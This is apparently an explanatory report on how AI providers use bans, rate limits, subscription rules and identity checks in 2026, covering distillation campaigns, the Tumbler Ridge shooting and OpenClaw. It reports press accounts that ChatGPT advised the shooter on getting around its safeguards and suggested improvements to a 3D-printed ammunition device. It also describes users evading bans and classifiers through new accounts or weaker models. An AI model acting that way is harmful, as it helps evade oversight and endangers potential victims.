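Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, it would have matched the February total in under six days. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies were apparently buying from the same resellers.

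Moonshot and DeepSeek appear in both columns, with much larger numbers in the second. Both came back after Anthropic had publicly named them, banned accounts and announced better detection. The growth is hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have become better at recognising this traffic. The later figures also include a different practice, in which both companies secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own.

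Anthropic also has an interest in these numbers, because the accused companies are its competitors and it used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The general claim has some outside support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a joint advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. The advisory makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, but it doesn't confirm the counts.

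One company, Zhipu, gave up on distilling Claude Fable's hacking skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, not because of bans. It turned to models with weaker safeguards.

### How many abusive accounts are live at once

A simple formula explains why so many bans can leave so much abuse in place. Let *r* be the number of abusive accounts that people create per day, and *L* the average number of days an account lasts before the provider bans it. The number of abusive accounts alive at any moment, *S*, is then

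*S* = *r* × *L*

Suppose resellers create 500 accounts a day and each lasts exactly 7 days. The accounts alive today are the 7 most recent daily batches, or 3,500 accounts. If some accounts last a day and others a month, the total is still 3,500 as long as the average is 7 days, because the shares of a batch that survive to each age add up to the average lifetime. This result, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds as long as the creation rate *r* and the average lifetime *L* stay fairly stable.

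The example happens to match the number of accounts at Alibaba's peak, but Anthropic has not published how quickly those accounts were created or how long they lasted. Creating 50 accounts a day that each last 70 days would also give 3,500.

Faster bans reduce *L*. The table assumes that each account sends 860 exchanges a day, roughly the average at Alibaba's peak.

| Average lifetime | Live accounts at 500 new ones a day | Exchanges a day | New accounts a day needed to keep 3,500 alive |
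|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3,500 | 3 million | 500 |
| 1 day | 500 | 430,000 | 3,500 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 18,000 | 84,000 |

If the operators can't create accounts any faster, banning them after one day instead of seven prevents six sevenths of the distillation. If they can, they create seven times as many, and the earlier bans only raise their costs. Whether this matters depends on the price of an account. At a hypothetical price of $2, an account that lasts a week provides about 6,000 exchanges for 0.03 cents each. If it lasts a day, each exchange costs 0.2 cents, which a company training a large model would hardly notice. If it lasts an hour, each costs more than 5 cents, and millions of exchanges start to get expensive.

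The calculation is different for hacking, because the harm doesn't grow steadily with time. Cutting an account's lifetime from a week to a day limits how many victims it can reach, but still leaves time for eight three-hour break-ins. To protect the first victim, the provider would have to refuse the request or ban the account within the first three hours.

Banning a whole network at once has a strong but short effect. A network that loses all 3,500 of its accounts and adds 500 a day is back to full size in a week, or immediately if the operator has a second pool ready, as Alibaba did. Mass bans therefore work best if the provider also learns to recognise the replacement accounts, which is the purpose of attributing accounts to an organisation rather than banning them one by one.

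The formula also shows why the total number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. When the number of live abusive accounts is stable, the provider bans as many per day as people create. In the example, it bans 500 a day whether accounts last an hour or a week, although there is 168 times as much abuse when they last a week. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year come to about 63,000 a day. Assuming all of these accounts were abusive, the same total would result from about 63,000 being live at any time with an average lifetime of one day, or about 440,000 with an average lifetime of one week.

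Speed has a price for innocent users. A provider that decides within an hour has little to go on besides the sign-up details and the first few requests, and an honest new customer who connects an agent on the first day can look much like a reseller. The people most at risk from very fast bans are thus newcomers, who have no history that could clear them. (Identity checks aim at *r* instead, by making new accounts harder to create.)

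### Tumbler Ridge

This arithmetic doesn't help against a single person who opens one more account. OpenAI had banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before her attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

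Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers found that the user had broken the usage policy, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers didn't refer the case to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold at the time.

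OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who open new accounts, including people banned for violent content. It missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Detection worked as designed in this case. A classifier found the account, and human reviewers banned it, the most severe sanction a provider can impose by itself. But a ban only ends a person's access through one account, and the provider can't monitor that person afterwards unless it recognises their next account. OpenAI therefore lost track of someone it had just judged too dangerous to keep as a user.

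O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral rule in the months before the letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the old rule, reviewers looked for signs of a concrete and imminent plan. The new criteria recognise that a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

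The new wording covers accounts that OpenAI discovers from now on. Accounts it banned under the old rule raise the same question, but O'Leary doesn't mention any plan to review them. Reviewing the most serious cases would be an obvious step, since the company has already found them.

### Should a provider call the police?

British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting and saved eight lives (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The police can do things that no provider can, such as visit someone, speak to the family and look for weapons. But the claim is hard to verify because nobody knows what the police would have done. The call would have come eight months before the attack, and OpenAI's reviewers had seen no imminent plan in the person's messages.

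A looser rule would also probably send police mostly to harmless people, because novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts all write about violence, but very few of them ever commit it. This may be worth it if the visits are careful and one of them prevents a school shooting. But unlike a wrongful ban, a police visit and the record it leaves can't be undone. O'Leary promised more transparency about reports to the police, which could make it possible to judge the new criteria by the number of referrals and their outcomes.

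So far, all the legal pressure on providers has been toward stricter enforcement. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after survivors joined the litigation in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk out of mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). A person banned by mistake, however, can usually recover little under contracts that cap the provider's liability, as Anthropic's does. A company that compares these risks will tend to flag, ban and report more people, whether or not this makes anyone safer.

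### What courts and regulators have done since

Much of the dispute has been about access to the chat logs. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner asked the company in February for information about its policies and its interactions with the shooter, but OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

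OpenAI has had less success in California. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to the Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI and Altman wanted everything sealed, but the judge found that they had given no compelling reason. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. That finding concerns one dispute about sealed documents, but if other courts follow it, everyone whose chats a provider flags and stores will have less protection than they might expect.

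The logs may show that the missed phone call was only part of the failure. The magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards, and had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. Judge Corley said a central issue in the lawsuits was how the chatbot answered a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. If these reports are accurate, the model itself should have refused. It also matters which conversations took place on the second account, since those are the ones a more effective ban would have prevented.

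Altman wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. An AI safety advocate quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) thinks the bill's effect will depend on details still to be decided. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Sharma has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code.

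### Counting the returns that nobody notices

OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account because the police had published her name, which almost never happens with banned users. If she had never attacked anyone, her ban would probably still look like a success in the company's records. There is no way to tell how many other bans look successful because a new account was never found.

Published cases can't show how often banned users return, because providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. People who run large operations are probably more persistent than the average banned user, so these cases may exaggerate how often people return. But they also leave out everyone who returned unnoticed, which makes returning look less common than it is.

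There is also no comparison group. Measuring the net effect of bans, meaning the share of harm they prevent after subtracting returns and moves to other models, requires knowing what similar people do when they aren't banned. A provider can't leave would-be killers alone for an experiment, but it could run one on milder abuse, such as unauthorised resale. It could take 2,000 newly detected reseller accounts, ban a random half at once, and put a strict usage cap on the other half for two weeks. It could then compare how much traffic each group's operators send in total, including through any new accounts it can link to them. The result would still miss returns that the provider fails to link. But a cap might work better than a ban, since it gives the operator less reason to open a new account and lets the provider keep monitoring the old one.

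Providers could also publish the dates of the first known misuse, the detection, the ban and the first known return for every case they describe. Anthropic has given only the detection date and an approximate ban date for GTG-1002, and none of these dates for GTG-20006.

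## Rate limits and restrictions on subscription plans

Usage caps and plan restrictions both leave an account open. A cap limits how much the holder can use it, while a plan restriction rules out some ways of using a subscription or charges extra for them. These measures affect many more people than bans do, because every account has limits, even if its holder has done nothing wrong. Providers use them to curb misuse and to save computing capacity, and the biggest disputes of 2026 were about capacity.

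### How a rate limit works

Anthropic's API uses a method called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. (The tokens in the name are units of allowance, not fragments of text.) The bucket holds up to *B* units and refills at a fixed rate of *r* units per second. Each request uses up one unit. When the bucket is empty, the server rejects further requests until it has refilled a little. In any period of *t* seconds, an account can therefore make at most this many requests:

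*B* + *r* × *t*

Suppose the bucket holds 60 units, which limits the size of a burst, and gains one per second. The shop's agent comes back from an overnight outage and sends 100 requests at once. The server accepts 60 and rejects 40, which go through if the harness waits 40 seconds and tries again. Over a full day, the same bucket allows 60 + 86,400 = 86,460 requests, almost all of them from the refill rate. An agent that sends 2,000 requests a day can therefore get 40 errors in one morning while using just over 2% of its daily allowance.

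Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation and counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. It also caps monthly spending, which can be the tighter limit. In the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send the Claude Sonnet 4 models 2 million input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens a minute, but can spend only $500 a month. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). At those prices, an organisation that used both token limits in full would spend $12 a minute and reach its monthly cap in 42 minutes. Its agents would then stop until the next month unless it got a higher limit.

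### Why agents and flat prices conflict

Claude subscriptions limit usage in each five-hour window and each week. Few people use their full allowance, since they sleep and have other things to do, and this makes a flat price possible. An agent, however, can use the full allowance every week.

In an April discussion on the forum Hacker News, a commenter guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15% of the maximum and an OpenClaw user six to eight times as much as a human. If a fully used allowance on a $200 plan cost the provider $600, a typical person would cost $90 and a busy agent $600. The average cost per subscriber would then exceed $200 once more than about 22% of subscribers ran such agents. Above that share, the provider would have to lose money, raise the price for everyone or restrict the agents. The share is also likely to grow, because a flat price is most attractive to the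 people who use the most.

Estimates of what an agent really uses vary enormously. The Next Web put a day of continuous OpenClaw use at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices without naming a source. The analyst who wrote Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* used the agent for coding, document review and other daily work, and gave a cost of $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, still about four to eight times the price of the most expensive individual plan at the time. (API prices may include a profit, so Anthropic's own costs could be lower.)

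### The OpenClaw dispute

OpenClaw is a free harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It gives a model lasting memory and tools, and lets people send the model instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Many users connected it to their Claude subscriptions.

Anthropic's first measures in 2026 mostly affected a different tool, OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code that sent false identification so that its requests appeared to come from Claude Code. On 9 January Anthropic began blocking such requests on its servers. Garry's List, a site of the investor Garry Tan, reported that it did so without warning. VentureBeat reported that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told users that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Shihipar also acknowledged that abuse filters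 had automatically banned some of these users by mistake and said the company was reversing those bans.

In February Anthropic added the rule to its documentation. The wording quoted by Engineer's Codex barred developers of other products from offering a Claude login or routing requests through their users' subscriptions. Many users concluded that the rule also banned tools built on Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, but Anthropic then said that nothing was changing for the SDK.

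Anthropic ended subscription coverage for OpenClaw on 4 April and announced that other outside harnesses would follow. According to the email to subscribers that firloop posted in *Tell HN*, they could still connect OpenClaw to their Claude account but would have to pay for its usage on top of their subscription. Anthropic attributed the change to the "outsized strain" these tools put on its systems. It offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and a refund for anyone who preferred to leave. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate and say they delayed the change by a week.

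In May Anthropic announced a compromise under which each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for agents, including OpenClaw, from 15 June. The credit would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, according to Zed, whose code editor the change affected. Anthropic's own Agent SDK and its command for running Claude Code from a script would also draw on this credit instead of the normal plan limits, so subscribers who had been running those tools within their plan could end up worse off. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described many critical replies, some from people who claimed to be switching to OpenAI's Codex.

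Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), the SDK, scripted Claude Code and "third-party app usage" would continue to draw on subscription limits. The pause did not restore the pre-April situation for everyone. Three weeks later, Anthropic still billed usage separately when a blogger connected a Claude login to Pi, another outside harness, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The exemption may cover only apps built on Anthropic's SDK, but the notice doesn't define "third-party app usage".

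Since October, Max subscribers can also claim $100 or $200 a month in API credits, which they can spend through an ordinary API key. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* excludes the cheaper Pro plan. The shop owner's agent makes 2,000 requests a day. If each request takes 5,000 input and 200 output tokens, the agent costs $36 a day at the April price of Sonnet 4.6, and $200 in credits would last less than six days. She could make the credits last longer with a cheaper model or with caching, which lowers the price of text the harness sends repeatedly.

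### Google's suspensions

Google responded to the same kind of use by suspending accounts. Some subscribers had used their login for Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with AI agents, to run OpenClaw on its Gemini models. In mid-February Google began suspending their accounts, including those of people who paid $250 a month for its Ultra plan.

Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users and that Google needed a quick way to shut it off. VentureBeat noted that Google framed this as a problem of access and load, not security. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Mohan's explanation that more than 90% of the traffic in many of the suspended accounts came through outside tools. Mohan also acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, so "malicious" is an odd description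 of their usage.

Users reported receiving no warning. One of them, Aminreza_Khoshbahar, asked in the Google developer forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* why Google hadn't blocked the connection instead of restricting a paying customer. Others had waited days or weeks for a reply. One user was sent back and forth between two support departments. Another posted a reply from Google's support staff, who called the matter one of "zero tolerance" and said they couldn't reverse the suspension.

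On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring all accounts it had recently restricted over outside tools, and promised clear steps for getting an account back in future. The rule stayed in place, according to *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026). Google now recommends an API key to anyone who wants to use another company's coding agent with Gemini.

It's unclear how easily users could have known about the rule. Google's current terms for Gemini CLI, a related tool, name OpenClaw as an example of forbidden software. A commenter in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* traced that clause to a change made two days earlier, apparently after the suspensions began. Another user reported that OpenClaw had silently switched to the Antigravity login as a fallback. That user had technically broken the rule without choosing to, and a warning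 would probably have stopped it.

The extent of the suspensions is also disputed. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, but its support staff confirmed that the suspension covered Gemini CLI too. Some users claimed to have lost their whole Google account. PiunikaWeb found that an email posted by one of these users mentioned a policy violation but not OpenClaw, so the cause may have been something else.

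Problems continued after the mass reinstatement. A user in *Appeal for Account Suspension* denied ever using an outside tool. In *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, a developer who was evidently trying to comply asked for an official answer on whether a program may start Google's own tool and read its output without touching the login.

### Blocking the connection or banning the account

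Anthropic and Google thus used several different measures against people who were doing much the same thing.

| Measure in 2026 | What the user lost | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's block, January | Use of the subscription in the outside harness | None reported | The block stayed |
| Anthropic's accidental bans, January | The account | None reported | Anthropic set out to reverse them |
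| Google's suspensions, February | Antigravity and Gemini CLI, including permitted use | None, according to users | Google restored the accounts after about two weeks |
| Anthropic's billing change, April | Coverage of OpenClaw by the flat price | An email with a credit and refund offer | Outside harnesses can still run at extra cost |

Blocking a connection stops only the forbidden use. The user sees at once which tool caused the problem and can go back to the official one. If the provider has misidentified the tool, the user loses that connection but keeps the rest of the account. A developer known as banteg called Anthropic's January measure the gentlest possible, because the company sent most users a polite message when it could have closed their accounts or charged them API prices retroactively. Business Today (2026) reported that Steinberger complained in February that Google just banned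 people, while Anthropic at least got in touch about problems.

The one advantage of a ban over a block is that fewer users will try the next workaround if they risk losing their account. Blocking only works as long as the provider can recognise the harness, and a developer can change the false identification whenever the provider learns to spot it. Immediately after the January block, OpenCode's team launched a new $200 tier that reportedly sent traffic through a business gateway instead.

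This could justify banning someone who keeps evading a block after a clear warning, but not banning users as a first step. Google may have found it easier to measure each account's share of outside traffic than to recognise every outside request, but then it could have put a strict cap on accounts with a large share, which would have relieved its servers just as fast.

### Capacity or competition?

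Critics didn't believe capacity was the whole reason. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the blocks a paranoid attempt to force developers into Claude Code, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. The charge is plausible because OpenClaw users can easily change models, whereas a company that controls the harness keeps its customers even when a rival's model improves.

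Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the April change by saying that Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way these tools are used. He also said that outside tools often bypassed the company's prompt cache, which saves the server from reprocessing the earlier conversation with each request. An agent that bypasses the cache therefore costs more for the same work.

The best reply came from the Hacker News user goosejuice, who doesn't use OpenClaw and argued that subscriptions already have hard limits, which Anthropic can lower if they are too generous. Subscribers can also use their full allowance with Claude Code, which has its own commands for repeating and scheduling tasks. Two people could therefore put the same load on Anthropic's servers but pay very different amounts, depending on who wrote their harness.

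Lower limits for everyone would also hurt people who work intensively for a few hours and then stop, but another commenter proposed counting round-the-clock use more heavily, whatever the tool. Anthropic could handle the cache problem similarly, since its API limits for most models already count only uncached input. The capacity problem was real, but solving it didn't require a rule about who made the harness.

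Some of the evidence counts against favouritism as the main motive. Steinberger joined OpenAI on 14 February, which made the April change look like retaliation, but Anthropic had started blocking outside harnesses five weeks before he joined. The May plan would also have moved Anthropic's own tools for automated use to the separate credit, so the dividing line would have been between human and automated use, as the capacity argument implies.

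OpenAI took the opposite approach and worked with OpenCode so that Codex subscribers could use their plan there. A provider can therefore allow outside harnesses on a subscription, at least for a while. Anthropic may not have been able to do the same, because it had more of the heaviest users and, according to Axios, was struggling to get enough computing power. OpenAI also had a reason to allow them, since it was trying to win customers.

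Anthropic probably had both motives. For a restricted user, the motive matters less than whether the rule was clear at the time of purchase and what happens to money already paid. Anthropic offered refunds in April, while some of Google's suspended users had paid for a year in advance and kept getting no answer. In September, Max subscribers filed a class action claiming that Anthropic had misled them about what they would get, according to ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge.

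### Do these limits stop misuse?

Neither company presented its restrictions on outside harnesses as mainly a safety measure, but one can make a safety case for them. OpenClaw has had security problems, and a provider can control its own harness more closely. However, most of the actors in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used the official tool, Claude Code, and the restrictions don't prevent anyone from running OpenClaw with an API key. Using a key costs more, which greatly affects hobbyists but doesn't affect criminals with stolen keys, because the keys' owners are billed.

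Anthropic says its API limits exist partly "to mitigate misuse". Limits can do this when the harm depends on volume. A spammer or scammer who needs millions of messages has to pay for them and wait whenever they reach the limit. If each message earns only a fraction of a cent, a higher price can make the scheme unprofitable.

Any usage limit high enough to be useful to honest customers also allows small harmful tasks. Suppose a criminal has a model write a 30,000-token piece of malware and rewrite it 20 times, with the previous version as input each time. That takes about 600,000 input tokens and 600,000 output tokens, which cost $11 at Sonnet 4.6's April price. The lowest tier's monthly cap would allow more than 40 such tasks. A cap low enough to prevent even one would also stop a student from finishing a programming project.

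Spending caps protect the victims of key theft. A thief who steals a key from an organisation in the lowest tier can run up a bill of at most $500 a month, and the owner can set the limit lower. If the shop normally spends $36 a day, a monthly limit of $1,200 would leave it some room and still limit the loss, though the shop would need a higher tier. But the thief and the shop's agent use the same allowance, so the refunds stop once the thief has spent it.

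### Would a cap have stopped the distillers?

Distillation requires a high volume of exchanges, but spreading them over many accounts can keep each account well below a rate limit. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, some 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A limit of one request per second would allow 100 times as many, and Anthropic's standard limits for organisations are far higher than that.

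An earlier disclosure suggests even lighter use. Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. This is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day if every account lasted the full 45 days. Many probably didn't last that long. If each lasted a week, it would have averaged about 165 a day, which a busy person could reach.

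The monthly spending cap comes closer to restricting use. If each exchange takes 1,000 input and 3,000 output tokens, 860 exchanges a day cost about $41 at the Sonnet 4.6 price, and an account in the lowest tier would reach its $500 cap after 12 days. An operator whose accounts last a week would not reach it at that rate. Longer conversations would reach the cap sooner, and Fortune (2026) reports that the distillers allegedly used long ones.

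A provider could set a much lower daily cap, but the operator can then open more accounts. The table shows how many accounts the operator would need to sustain 3 million exchanges a day, and how the same cap would affect the shop's agent if it sends its 2,000 requests evenly over 24 hours.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed for 3 million exchanges | When the shop's agent stops |
|---|---|---|
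| 2,000 | 1,500 | It can finish the day |
| 860 | about 3,500 | After about 10 hours |
| 430 | about 7,000 | After about 5 hours |
| 100 | 30,000 | After 72 minutes |

With a cap high enough not to restrict the shop, the distillers could have sent the same traffic from fewer than half the accounts they had. A cap low enough to halve their traffic would stop the shop's agent for most of the day. The distillers could then recover by doubling their accounts, which the shop can't do without breaking the rules. These figures are averages, so a cap of 860 would still have slowed any accounts that were busier than the rest.

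Limits that depend on an account's history are more promising. Anthropic may start new organisations in an "Evaluation" tier, with lower limits that rise automatically as they build up a record. Resellers who constantly replace banned accounts would be stuck with the lowest limits, while an established shop keeps its full allowance. Honest newcomers would also start with low limits, but that is still much better than a mistaken ban. Resellers can get around the limits by letting accounts age before using them, or by stealing keys from established customers. They can also spread their traffic over several cloud platforms that sell the same model, as the resellers in Anthropic's February disclosure did, so a limit on one platform covers only part of their traffic.

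Anthropic gives no figure for how much misuse its limits prevent. It could publish the share of banned accounts that had ever reached a limit before the ban. If hardly any had, the limits did little to restrain those accounts. A high share would be harder to interpret, because an abuser who hits a limit may continue from another account. To measure the effect of stricter limits, Anthropic could lower the starting limits for a random half of new accounts, then compare the two halves on confirmed abuse and on how many honest new users give up.

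## Identity checks and access reserved for verified users

Resellers can get around both bans and usage caps by opening more accounts, since a new email address costs almost nothing. An identity check ties an account to a person. If the provider bans that account and recognises the person at the next check, they can return only by using someone else's identity.

In the earlier example, an account cost a reseller $2 and lasted a day, so each of its 860 exchanges cost about 0.2 cents. If a usable identity costs another $50 (also an invented figure), each exchange costs about 6 cents, roughly what it would cost if the provider banned unverified accounts within an hour. The identity check would deter the reseller about as much as the faster ban, and the provider wouldn't have to judge newcomers on their first few requests.

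This only works if the reseller can't avoid the check. If a provider checked one new account in ten at random, the reseller could abandon those accounts and open 11% more. Checks are more effective when the provider aims them at suspicious accounts or at a capability the abuser needs. They also have to cover both the account that gets banned and the next one. OpenAI would have learned little from checking the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account if it had never verified the first.

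### What happens during a check

Anthropic began asking some consumer users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The company said the checks applied to "a few use cases" but didn't say which, as Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see the prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A user who gets the prompt therefore can't tell whether Anthropic suspects them of anything.

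If the shop owner is asked to verify her identity, Persona Identities, which runs the checks for Anthropic, asks where her document was issued. She photographs her passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, which helps show that the document is hers. She needs the physical document, undamaged and unexpired. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, student cards, temporary paper IDs or digital driving licences. If she verifies as a business, she also gives the business's legal name, address and registration number.

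If a user's photo for the identity check is blurry, she can try again several times and then ask Anthropic for help through a form. A failed check only means that Anthropic doesn't know who she is. Even if she passes, Anthropic may still ban her account for breaking the rules, and she then has to use the ordinary appeal form.

Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use them and how long to keep them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but the company says it doesn't copy the images. It also promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing, though it will hand over data when the law requires it. Anthropic's help page gives no retention period. Gadget Review adds that Persona produces a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric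 data.

Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who the user is. If this rules out comparing new applicants with people it has banned, a ban still applies mostly to the account rather than the person. Making that comparison would require someone to keep a record of banned people for as long as their bans last, including those Anthropic banned by mistake.

### Why a classifier can't read intent

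Anthropic's strongest argument for knowing who its users are comes from biology, where much research is dual-use, meaning that the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Its September report describes five such cases and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

One grant application that came through a covert platform for life scientists proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work could help both vaccine developers and weapons developers. Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchanges, but the company investigated further, partly because the work would take place in a military institute's laboratory even though the researchers appeared to be civilians.

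In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. Classifiers blocked this research on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help.

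The classifiers didn't stop the third project. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The applicant wanted to find a gene that suppresses the body's defences and show that removing it weakens the virus. But anyone who knows which gene matters could also try to preserve or strengthen it.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports, which could hide a weapon or protect an unpublished result. Anthropic's classifier hardly intervened in either case, because the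 company designed it to keep novices from building known weapons.

A classifier that receives only the text must give the same score to a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer who send the same request. More training can't fix this, since the difference between them isn't in the text, and a skilled weapons developer will ask for what a vaccine researcher would ask for. Suppose 100,000 people send such a request and 10 of them have harmful aims. Suppose also that 90% of the harmless users can pass a check of their identity and institution, but only one of the 10 others can. (These numbers are again invented.)

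| Rule | Harmless users blocked | Harmful users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the request | 0 | 0 |
| Block the request | 99,990 | 10 |
| Allow it for verified users only | 9,999 | 9 |

Verification lets through about 90,000 harmless users and still blocks nine of the ten harmful ones. Nearly everyone it excludes is also harmless, so failing the check is very weak evidence that a person intends harm.

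Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities withheld from the general public. It wants to use information about the account and the institution, and to retain enough data to detect misuse later. The argument is convincing about the limits of classifiers but less so about how much knowing a user's institution helps, because the bird flu researcher also worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

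Anthropic's own historical example, the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, shows the same difficulty. The programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could have shown a real passport, named a real institute and honestly described a peaceful purpose. A provider that verified these details would have learned which government the institute answered to, and would then have had to decide whether to trust that government.

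In the two toxin cases, Anthropic used that kind of information to ban the researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether their research was acceptable.

### Access tiers for security work

Computer security has a similar problem, because a company testing its own defences and a criminal may need the same attack code. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing. In August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it would expand a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the scheme has had since October.

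| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
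| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

A firm that tests clients' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. An expert who works alone can't get Red Team Access. Firms need separate approval before they use their access for clients.

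Each tier still excludes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without retention.

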